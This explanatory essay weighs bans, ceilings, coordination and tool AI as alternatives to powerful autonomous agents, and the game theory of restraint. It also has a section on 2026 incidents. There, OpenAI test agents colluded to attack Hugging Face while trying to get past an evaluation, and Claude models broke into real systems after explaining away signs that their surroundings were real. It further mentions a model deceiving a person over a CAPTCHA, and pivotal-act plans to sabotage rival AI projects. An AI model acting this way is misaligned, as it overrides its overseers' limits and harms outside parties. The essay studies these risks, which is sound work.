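# Institutional alternatives to building powerful autonomous AI agents

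## What would it mean not to build powerful autonomous agents?

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps, with limited human direction. If someone asks for help organising a conference, a chatbot gives a list of advice, while an agent may compare venues, write to the speakers and pay a deposit. The strongest agents run on models from a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies, and many of the researchers who worry about the dangers, try to make agents safe. Some researchers, campaigners and officials instead want people to agree not to build the most powerful autonomous agents, or to limit them, and to seek the benefits from AI that does not act on its own.

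### What makes a system an agent

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent." *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI's definition emphasizes finishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own steps and tool use. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes agency as a matter of degree. It lists four traits that make a system more of an agent: pursuing complex goals, coping with complex environments, making and revising its own plans, and acting directly instead of advising a person who then acts. By that measure, a program that carries out a computer intrusion by itself is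 far more of an agent than a chatbot that gives tips to a human hacker.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a scaffold, which is often a fairly simple piece of software. The scaffold gives the model an instruction, converts the reply into an action such as opening a web page or running a program, feeds the result back, and repeats until the model reaches the goal or gets stuck. In 2023, small open-source projects such as AutoGPT turned chatbots into agents this way, as Toner and colleagues recount. Any attempt to limit agents has to account for this, because a model that its developer released for conversation can later be turned into an agent by someone else.

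Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person approving or directing its steps. A purchasing agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every order, and a lot if it receives a budget for the year and reports only at the end of it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from "efficacy", a system's power to change its surroundings. The same model would have low efficacy as a financial adviser that can only recommend trades, and high efficacy as one that executes trades worth millions.

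A system is goal-directed when it chooses actions because of their expected effect on some outcome. A robot that compares several routes and takes the one it predicts will be quickest is goal-directed, but a thermostat is not, because it follows a fixed rule. By contrast, tool AI usually refers to systems that answer questions, make predictions or do bounded tasks under human direction and pursue no aims of their own, such as a medical program that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject.

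The rest of the debate is about two problems, alignment and coordination. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If a shop tells an agent to raise its customer ratings and the agent deletes the bad reviews, the agent pursues its goal well but is misaligned. A coordination problem arises when parties acting separately produce a result they would all have preferred to avoid. This can happen without any AI. Fishing crews who share a stock, for example, can each gain by catching more, whatever the others do, until no fish remain.

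### The case against full autonomy

Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, make the most direct argument for a limit. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), sorts systems into five levels by who controls what the program does. A shop's complaints desk can illustrate the levels.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | At the complaints desk |
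|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | The model summarises a complaint and a clerk reads it |
| Router | Which ready-made path to take | How each path works | The model sends the complaint to refunds or to repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the program does overall | The model fills in and submits a refund |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Which functions exist | The model checks the order, pays, writes to the customer and closes the case |
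| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing further, once it starts | The model writes and runs a new program to get records the desk could not reach |

Their main claim is that risk grows as users cede more control. They collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, drew out fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and examined how each fares as autonomy rises. Some risks exist at every level of autonomy because the underlying language model makes mistakes, but they grow when one wrong step leads to another. A mistake that would do little harm in a summary can lead a multi-step agent to make a wrong payment and then send a wrong letter. Privacy and security get steadily worse as autonomy rises; for example, an agent that can use its owner's bank account to buy things can also empty it.

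Mitchell and colleagues consider the step from the fourth level to the fifth the most important. Up to the fourth, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. At the fifth, an agent writes and runs its own code, so it can open breaches no developer foresaw and may override the controls meant to stop it. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, with reliable overrides and tests that an agent stays within its bounds. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and it took people comparing one warning system with another to find the error.

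They also answer those who want full autonomy. Some advocates hope it would teach us about human intelligence or offset human error. Others expect it to come with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas), which might help with climate change and hunger. The reply is that artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds it, should still leave people some control.

The argument has two weak points. First, it is qualitative, and nobody counted how often agents at each level cause harm. Second, the finding of "no clear benefit" from full autonomy seems inconsistent with the paper's own tally, in which agents become more helpful at every level, including the last. It is plausible that the extra help is not worth the extra danger, but the paper does not estimate the size of either.

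It is also unclear what "fully autonomous" covers. The scale puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, while the paper's text limits this to code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a closed workspace meets only the first description. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, so a coding agent working on a task its user set would be acceptable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt a six-step scale from self-driving cars and reserve the top step for systems that perform all tasks without oversight or control. Depending on which wording a legislator copied, a ban on full autonomy could cover software tools in everyday use or almost nothing now on sale.

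### What agents can do, and what happened in 2026

In May 2024, participants in the Georgetown workshop asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular Washington library, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have improved quickly since then. METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks this progress with a "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for a task that an agent has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Developers have since released stronger models. However, the time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an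 agent can run unattended. The tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear tests of success, and agents do worse on messier work.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose researchers had argued against full autonomy the year before. METR's investigation (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that they were trying to work out how to get past the evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. In September, Anthropic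 published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models, also being tested, had entered real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and continued with their tasks even where this could do harm. The models worked alone, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide.

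Both camps can cite these events. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. When it rebuilt one of the scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. So better isolation and better training both appear to help. But 30% is a high rate for a severely harmful action, and the company concedes that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this serious. It cites the difficulty of such testing as one reason to support a coordinated, verifiable slowdown in AI development. Concern about agents inside AI companies predates the summer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents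 running without human knowledge.

The larger fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The 2026 incidents fell short of that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, but the harm could be extreme. The disagreement has not narrowed much over the year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern, whereas *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the scenarios only weakly plausible and recommends continued monitoring. Readers who accept the sceptical view have less reason to support strict limits, but loss of control is not the only reason for them.

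Some of the danger would remain even if engineers solved alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people could release a highly autonomous system on purpose. Agents could also cause damage through their interactions, even if each one does what its owner wants. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that each deploy agents for cyber attack and defence. The attacking agents learn that aggression works, the defending agents learn to strike back, and the states end up in a conflict. The essay cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and helped cause a 15-minute stock market crash that cost about a trillion dollars.

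### Three alternatives and the technical answer

One way to avoid these dangers is to limit the agents themselves. A ban rules out a class of system, such as agents at the top level of the Hugging Face scale. A ceiling allows agents up to a set limit, which might apply to the compute (computing power) used to train a model or to what an agent may do without approval. A delay holds development back until some condition is met. "Capability restraint" refers to those measures that slow, limit or steer the development of more capable AI. Restricting autonomy is a separate choice because, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues, developers can set an agent's autonomy by design, whatever its capability. For example, a bank could use the strongest model on the market and still require a person to approve each transfer.

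A limit that one company adopts does little if its rivals carry on, so other proposals try to coordinate the people who build and use agents. Developers could pause together, customers and insurers could refuse certain uses, and governments could pass laws or sign treaties. Such arrangements need verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreed limit. Coordination can also work without prohibitions. The SIPRI essay proposes neutral test sites where agents from different companies interact before they do so in the real world, and shared norms for how agents treat one another. It also argues that large-scale deployment is "not inevitable, but a choice".

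The remaining approach is to get the benefits of AI from systems that are not autonomous agents. For example, a model might predict which of a city's bridges will weaken first, and engineers and a council would then decide what to repair. An institution that people can question and overrule would still do the planning and acting. It is unclear how much slower and more expensive this would be than using agents. This matters because people will accept a ban on agents more readily if tools can do most of the same work.

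These alternatives differ from the technical answer, which is to build powerful agents and align them. If alignment succeeds, society keeps everything the agents can do. That approach depends largely on training and testing inside laboratories, while the alternatives depend more on companies keeping agreements they would profit from breaking and on governments that distrust each other finding ways to check compliance. The two approaches can be combined, and for some authors, progress on alignment determines how long restrictions should last. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call full autonomy undesirable unless a system is contained, robustly aligned and limited in what it can do. Adewumi and colleagues oppose full autonomy without any time limit, because some of their concerns, such as the human biases that AI absorbs from its training data, would remain even with better engineering. A delay is an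 intermediate option that gives alignment research more time but lasts only as long as the parties keep to it.

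## Why do developers build agents that many of them fear?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

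The signatories are a minority. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed, although the best-known researchers signed at higher rates. The signatories also worry about more than agents, though agents would do the work of automated AI research. Still, some of the most senior people at these companies fear where the work is heading and continue to do it. Part of the explanation is that agents are more useful to their users than tools, which people already debated in 2012. The rest is what each developer expects the others to do.

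### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* proposed that very advanced AI could be a tool. He then ran GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was assessing the institute, which hoped to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. A superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Karnofsky put the chance that the plan would end in catastrophe above 90%, even if a hundred of the best experts had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory before everything depended on it.

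Karnofsky modelled his alternative on Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one and displays the best. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his description, both tools and agents first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays the result and the reasoning behind it, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky believed that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out, so he expected tools to be the default form of advanced AI as well. Such a tool would have no reason to trick its user, and it could help people study the safety of agents before building any.

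He also answered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He argued that anyone willing to do that would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and would hardly stop to apply a safety theory that slowed the project down. He thought the sensible response would be security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would be both more economical and more intelligent than tools. The economic argument is that people slow the software down. Suppose a trading firm's software takes half a second to choose a trade and an employee takes half a second to approve it. Making the software ten times faster cuts the total from 1 second to 0.55, and the employee now accounts for about nine-tenths of the wait. However fast the software becomes, the firm can never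 trade more than twice as fast as it first did unless it removes the employee. The benefit of removing people therefore grows as AI improves.

Keeping people involved may not add much safety, either. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of the human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

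The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can act. It can pick the examples it will learn most from, spend longer on hard problems and run its own experiments. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent with enough training should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except report. The proof holds for the best agent possible in principle, but it ignores the cost of training the agent and the consequences of its wrong actions. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power, and that law or fear of rare disasters could slow their adoption.

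The post *Tools want to become agents* describes a similar pressure even without competitors. If a company asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of everything the company has. The company's most capable resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan could well be to let the AI act.

People have goals and want help with them, but a system can help without having long-term goals of its own. A manager could give it a new task every morning and let it plan only until the evening. A system could also learn to imitate how a person works instead of searching for the action that best achieves an outcome. The main reason to build systems that do search this way is that they can find solutions people would have missed. The usual example is AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its games. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, also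 tends to make systems more goal-directed. Developers who want results beyond what people can achieve therefore have a reason to build such systems, though they could look for other methods.

### How the predictions have fared

Gwern's economic prediction has held up best. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, explains that companies make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could barely write code four years earlier and now writes most of the code at the big AI companies. Even safety researchers, who have the most reason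 to avoid agents, depend on them. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes had thought slowing down was pointless. He was "shocked" by how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and now thinks six extra months might matter.

These figures show that agents are heavily used, but they are a poor measure of value. A line of code can be worth a lot or nothing, and Anthropic sells the product it is describing. Software is also an unusually favourable case, because programmers can often test the result easily. The evidence does not show that agents have outperformed tools in medicine or public administration, where mistakes are harder to spot and someone has to be accountable for them.

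Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculation from execution. Language models came before the scaffolds that turn them into agents, so in that sense the tool did come first. But execution was also easy to add, and the developers added it themselves. His expectation that tools would have no motive for trickery looks less secure now. Language models learn from text written by people, who have aims and sometimes deceive each other, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only to predict text. *Aren't AIs just tools?* recalls that one of OpenAI's models planned to have a person solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. However, that model had a task and some means of acting on it, so the episode does not show that a model which only answers questions would deceive the person asking.

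Karnofsky also misjudged who would build agents. He imagined reckless programmers with no interest in safety research, but the leading companies now spend money on that research as well as on agents.

The claim that acting makes systems more intelligent is harder to judge. Much of what current models can do comes from predicting text in an enormous, fixed collection, which is closer to how a tool would be trained. Developers then add reinforcement learning, which has also helped, but it is unclear how much ability models would lose without it. If most of their ability comes from prediction, giving up agents would sacrifice speed and convenience but less intelligence than Gwern expected.

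There is least evidence for agents with long-term goals of their own. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 caused serious trouble with goals that lasted for only one task. The market has so far produced many agents, but there is little sign of any that pursue a goal over years.

### The reasons developers give

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI, a technology he considers dangerous, would leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers or deprive humanity of its benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei also considers it reckless to build too fast, so Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, so the question for him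 is how to build AI as well as whether to.

The two reasons need separate answers. The loss of benefits would count against restraint even if Anthropic had no rivals, and its weight depends on how much people would lose by waiting. The point about authoritarian powers counts against restraint only if they will go ahead whatever Anthropic does, or at least if nobody can persuade them to stop. If they would stop when others did, it becomes a reason to seek an agreement.

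Critics point to a simpler motive, which is money. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, deplores. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a $30 trillion market. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine but doubts that the industry should police itself. Quartz, discussing an essay Amodei published in January 2026, similarly concluded that the prize is too attractive for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it. The financial stakes extend well beyond the companies. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

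Developers can be motivated by money and still sincerely fear what they build, though. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Semafor that it "may be a good thing" if progress was slower. Shortages of memory chips and a retreat from open research were slowing the field at the time. A shortage that affects every company does not make any one of them fall behind, which may be why Hassabis could welcome it.

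Profit and national advantage do not always decide whether a technology gets built. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they have no explicit agreement against it. But much of this restraint came from regulators and social stigma, often before there was a large market to defend, whereas agents already have paying customers.

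### What kind of game is restraint?

Whether developers could stop together depends on what each would do if it knew the others had stopped. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models that give different answers.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Grace illustrates this with an arms race in which weapons cost one unit of wealth and a side with more weapons takes the other side's ten units. A country that arms alone gains nine, and its unarmed rival loses ten. If both arm, each loses the one unit it spent. Each country is still better off arming, because it gains nine rather than zero if its rival stays unarmed, and loses one rather than ten if its rival arms.

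A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other will help, and a hare if not. Cooperation can therefore fail if either hunter doubts that the other will help.

The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would keep racing after all its rivals had stopped. If each company would stop once the others did, the situation is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. Axios called it a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any company or country that slows alone risks defeat, and "Pacing the Frontier" likewise says that nobody can risk slowing down alone. That is true in both games, so it doesn't show which one the developers are in.

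The danger of the technology can turn the arms race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Grace's modified version, building has a 50% chance of destroying everyone, a loss of ten units for each side. Building alone loses one unit on average, so a side does better to abstain if the other abstains. If the other side builds, building loses six on average and abstaining loses ten, so each side does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma while the chance of destruction is below 45% and becomes a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side has any reason to build.

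The 45% threshold should not reassure anyone who puts the risk lower. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the model set that loss at 1,000 units instead of ten, a 1% risk would be enough to make abstaining the best response to a rival who abstains.

### A worked example

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) applies the same reasoning to two countries that could race to superintelligence. Its author, Joe Carlsmith, works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. In his example, one country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it alone rushes, 60% if its rival alone rushes and 10% if neither does.

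The best choice depends on these probabilities and on who leads the world if humanity survives. Carlsmith gives no numbers for how much the second matters. As an illustration, a future your country leads could be worth 1, a shared future 0.7, a future your rival leads 0.4 and extinction 0. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives its expected value to you. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to come first, and the risk depends only on which one does, the expected value is 0.33, halfway between 0.50 (your country comes first) and 0.16 (your rival does).

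| Your choice | If your rival holds back | If your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.33 |

If its rival holds back, a country does better by holding back too (0.63) than by rushing (0.50). If its rival rushes, it does better by rushing (0.33) than by holding back (0.16). If the rival values the outcomes the same way, the game is a stag hunt with two stable outcomes: both hold back or both rush. In either case, neither country would gain by changing its choice alone, but mutual restraint is worth nearly twice as much to each as a race.

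Restraint is still risky. Compared with rushing, it gains you 0.13 if your rival also holds back and loses you 0.17 if it does not, so it is the better choice only if you are more than about 57% sure your rival will hold back (0.17 divided by 0.30). The bar is higher with more competitors. With four rivals who decide independently, each would have to be about 87% likely to hold back, assuming a single one that rushed would leave you just as far behind. That may be one reason employees of competing companies want a government to set the same rule for all of them.

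The result also depends heavily on how much each side dislikes sharing. If you value the shared future at 0.5 instead of 0.7, mutual restraint is worth only 0.45, less than the 0.50 from rushing alone. Rushing is then your better choice whatever your rival does, even though a race is worth only 0.33 to you. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the value of the shared future falls below about 0.56, even if the risk of extinction stays the same. Rushing alone could also become slightly better if the countries wasted the time they gained. If mutual restraint cut the risk only to 30%, it would be worth 0.49 at the original values, compared with 0.50 for rushing alone.

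Other changes favour restraint. Carlsmith points out that two hurried projects may be more dangerous than one, because each can fail in its own way. If a race between the two countries raised the risk of extinction above about 77%, regardless of who won, you would do better to hold back even if your rival rushed.

A country can also do safety research that its rival can use, which is more useful than simply holding back. In one of Grace's models, a player divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and its safety work is half as useful to its rival as to itself. In the case Grace describes, the rival puts all its effort into capabilities. The player then does best by putting all its own effort into safety and giving up any chance of coming first, because it values a much safer victory for the rival more than an unsafe victory of its own. This conclusion depends on the rival using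 the research, which it might not.

### A rival who denies the risk

Everything so far assumes that both countries believe in the danger. Suppose one country thinks the chance of extinction is zero but otherwise holds the values in the table. If the other country holds back, the first values rushing alone at 1 and a shared future at 0.7. If the other country rushes, the first values an even race, which it has half a chance of winning, at 0.7 and being left behind at 0.4. It will therefore rush whatever the other country does.

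In this respect it resembles a player in a prisoner's dilemma, but that player would welcome a binding agreement. A country that denies the risk gains nothing from such an agreement, and would prefer the race if delay has any disadvantage. Carlsmith considers this situation worse than either game. It also leads a country that sees the danger to rush, because rushing is the best response to a rival that rushes. On the numbers above, a 44% chance that the rival denies the risk is enough to make that country rush.

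The remedy therefore depends on which situation the parties are in. Two countries in a stag hunt mainly need good reasons to trust each other, so ways to check a rival's restraint matter a lot. In a prisoner's dilemma, the countries also need penalties for rushing or a larger share of the benefits for holding back. Evidence of the danger would probably win over a government that thinks the danger is imaginary more easily than either incentive would, and penalties would have to outweigh everything that government expects to gain.

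Amodei and some of his critics disagree partly about whether rivals would also hold back if one side did. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. This is a reasonable opening in a stag hunt, where each side does best to cooperate if the other does, and it would reveal something about China's intentions. Carlsmith warns that assuming the worst can be self-fulfilling, since a country that expects its rival to rush will rush too, which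 gives the rival a reason to rush.

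## Do agents turn social coordination problems into technical ones?

Rivals who expect each other to rush will struggle to agree on holding back, so a solution that did not depend on their agreement would be valuable. Some researchers hope that agents could provide one, in which case engineers would solve a problem that people have failed to solve by negotiating. In one version, a single developer builds a powerful, well-aligned agent, which then does what an agreement would have done, for example by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous agent. In the other, everyone has an agent, and these agents strike deals for their users so easily that far fewer disputes need a law or a treaty.

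### Could the right goal replace cooperation?

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that even a superintelligence would not need to pursue goals. Many of his colleagues assumed it would, partly because of theorems showing that others can exploit anyone whose preferences break certain rules of rational choice. Shah observed that these theorems do not apply to a system without preferences. He expected developers to build goal-directed systems by default because they are efficient, but he thought the dangers of such systems justified a search for alternatives.

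Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, replied in the comments that the alternatives might be no better. Dai argued that goal-directed agents are efficient without extra work, and that existing theory about them might one day let someone reason rigorously about their safety. Dai added that such agents can avoid some human failings, whereas the alternatives mostly keep people in charge of decisions, and people are open to corruption and manipulation, conceal their intentions and fail to cooperate.

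Suppose ten countries share a river and use tool AI to plan its dams. All ten governments still have to accept and follow the plan, however good it is. An agent that had a suitable goal and ran the dams itself would not need the governments to cooperate.

Shah answered that the agent's goal has to come from people too, since a goal from anywhere else would almost certainly lead to catastrophe, and so the goal could carry the same failings. Dai suggested that developers could get around this by telling the agent to do what idealised people would want (roughly, people who know more and haven't been manipulated), giving it a method for resolving philosophical questions, or writing a list of values by hand. Shah thought that systems without goals could mostly use the same remedies. Real people could choose to defer to the idealised ones, or instruct such a system to apply the philosophical method.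 A written list would help only if people are better at stating their values than at living by them.

Dai conceded the point about philosophical method but not the one about idealised people. He argued that someone might corrupt the real people before they could defer, whereas an agent whose goal was to defer would still do so. Shah accepted this and agreed that it was unclear whether a system without goals could do anything similar. Dai claimed only that the two approaches looked about equally unpromising overall.

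The agent's remaining advantage is that a goal developers set early can outlast later corruption, but any mistake in that goal can also persist. The agent would remove the need for cooperation after its launch, but the governments on the river would first have to agree whose idealised wishes it should follow. They would probably bargain harder over that than over water, because the choice would be difficult to reverse. If they could not agree, whoever built the agent would choose for them.

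### One project acting for everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger of superintelligence, argued in 2021 that the problem was technical at any level of cooperation he found plausible. Even if a few projects or several major governments cooperated, he expected somebody else to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) three months to two years later, unless those governments were willing to start nuclear wars to prevent it. Short of war, he thought only an extremely capable agent could stop this, and nobody knew how to align one.

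Yudkowsky calls an intervention of this kind a "pivotal act". According to *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a digest of one of his essays, preventing further AGIs might take a lot of coordination, but an AGI would probably be intelligent enough to manage it. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He thinks nothing gentler would work, because a system powerful enough to stop every other project is too powerful to be harmless by default.

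Whether this makes the problem "technical" depends on whether we expect people to refrain from building AGI. If everyone refrained, there would be nothing to align. Yudkowsky assumed they would not and asked what engineers could do, though he acknowledged that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling. By 2023, however, he was calling on governments to prevent the largest training runs because he saw no way to align a superintelligence in time.

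The fullest objection to pivotal acts is *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It describes how the leading project might forcibly shut down every other project by hacking into its competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns against them, or threatening them until they stopped. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured something like this, though he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to.

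Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that another project will probably build an unsafe version eventually if the world lets it. But he rejects the conclusion that the first project to succeed should attack the rest. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible, and the outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch supports developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies planning to do it.

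He also argues that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. Competitors who learn of it will fear for their property and even physical safety, giving them a reason to build AGI first. The company would have to recruit people who are comfortable attacking others, and such people may not trust each other for long. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. If the race is a stag hunt, a plan to win by force would destroy the trust that restraint depends on.

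Some readers thought Critch had missed the main disagreement. One commenter replied that people who favour a pivotal act usually know that regulation would be better, but doubt that anyone can persuade the world's institutions in time. Another described a trade-off between technical ability and political power. Having unlimited amounts of either would make the other unnecessary, but nobody does, so a realistic plan needs some of both, and a shortage of one increases the need for the other. Critch liked this description, which fits the evidence better than the claim that the problem is wholly technical or wholly social.

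In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many institutions could each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse devices shuts down equipment that appears to be running rogue agents. Several states and companies would design, build and install the parts separately. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any effective measure would be, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague.

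Yudkowsky is right that enforcement on this scale is coercive, whoever does it. Critch's example also leaves out how the system would recognise a rogue agent, and one commenter wondered what it would do if the agent seemed to be in China or Russia. But a single company with a superintelligence would face the same questions, and would have less authority to answer them than a group of governments.

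### What alignment would leave unsolved

Grace thinks that people who worry about extinction respond to enormous obstacles in alignment with enormous effort, but treat similar obstacles to restraint as reasons not to try. In her account, they spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, found it very hard, and then dismissed slowing down as unrealistic because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She does not find it obvious that restraint is much harder than making safe versions of machines that could take over the world, before anyone makes an unsafe one.

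She suspects that people tend to treat any pressure as irresistible, and so see a temporary delay as no delay at all. They also tend to picture coordination as a treaty that every country signs, although much of it is more ordinary. For example, almost nobody eats sand, because people know it would do them no good. Few people wear Victorian clothes in public, even if they find them more attractive than modern ones, because it would look strange. In the 1940s, Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged for journals to hold back nuclear research that could have helped Germany.

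None of this shows that restraint would work, and Grace has no strong view on whether people should attempt any particular measure. Her sand example would apply to AI only if developers came to believe that a powerful agent would harm whoever built it, but today's agents earn their developers money. Still, as her comparison suggests, anyone who rejects restraint because it has, say, a one in ten chance of success should also estimate the chance that engineers will solve alignment in time.

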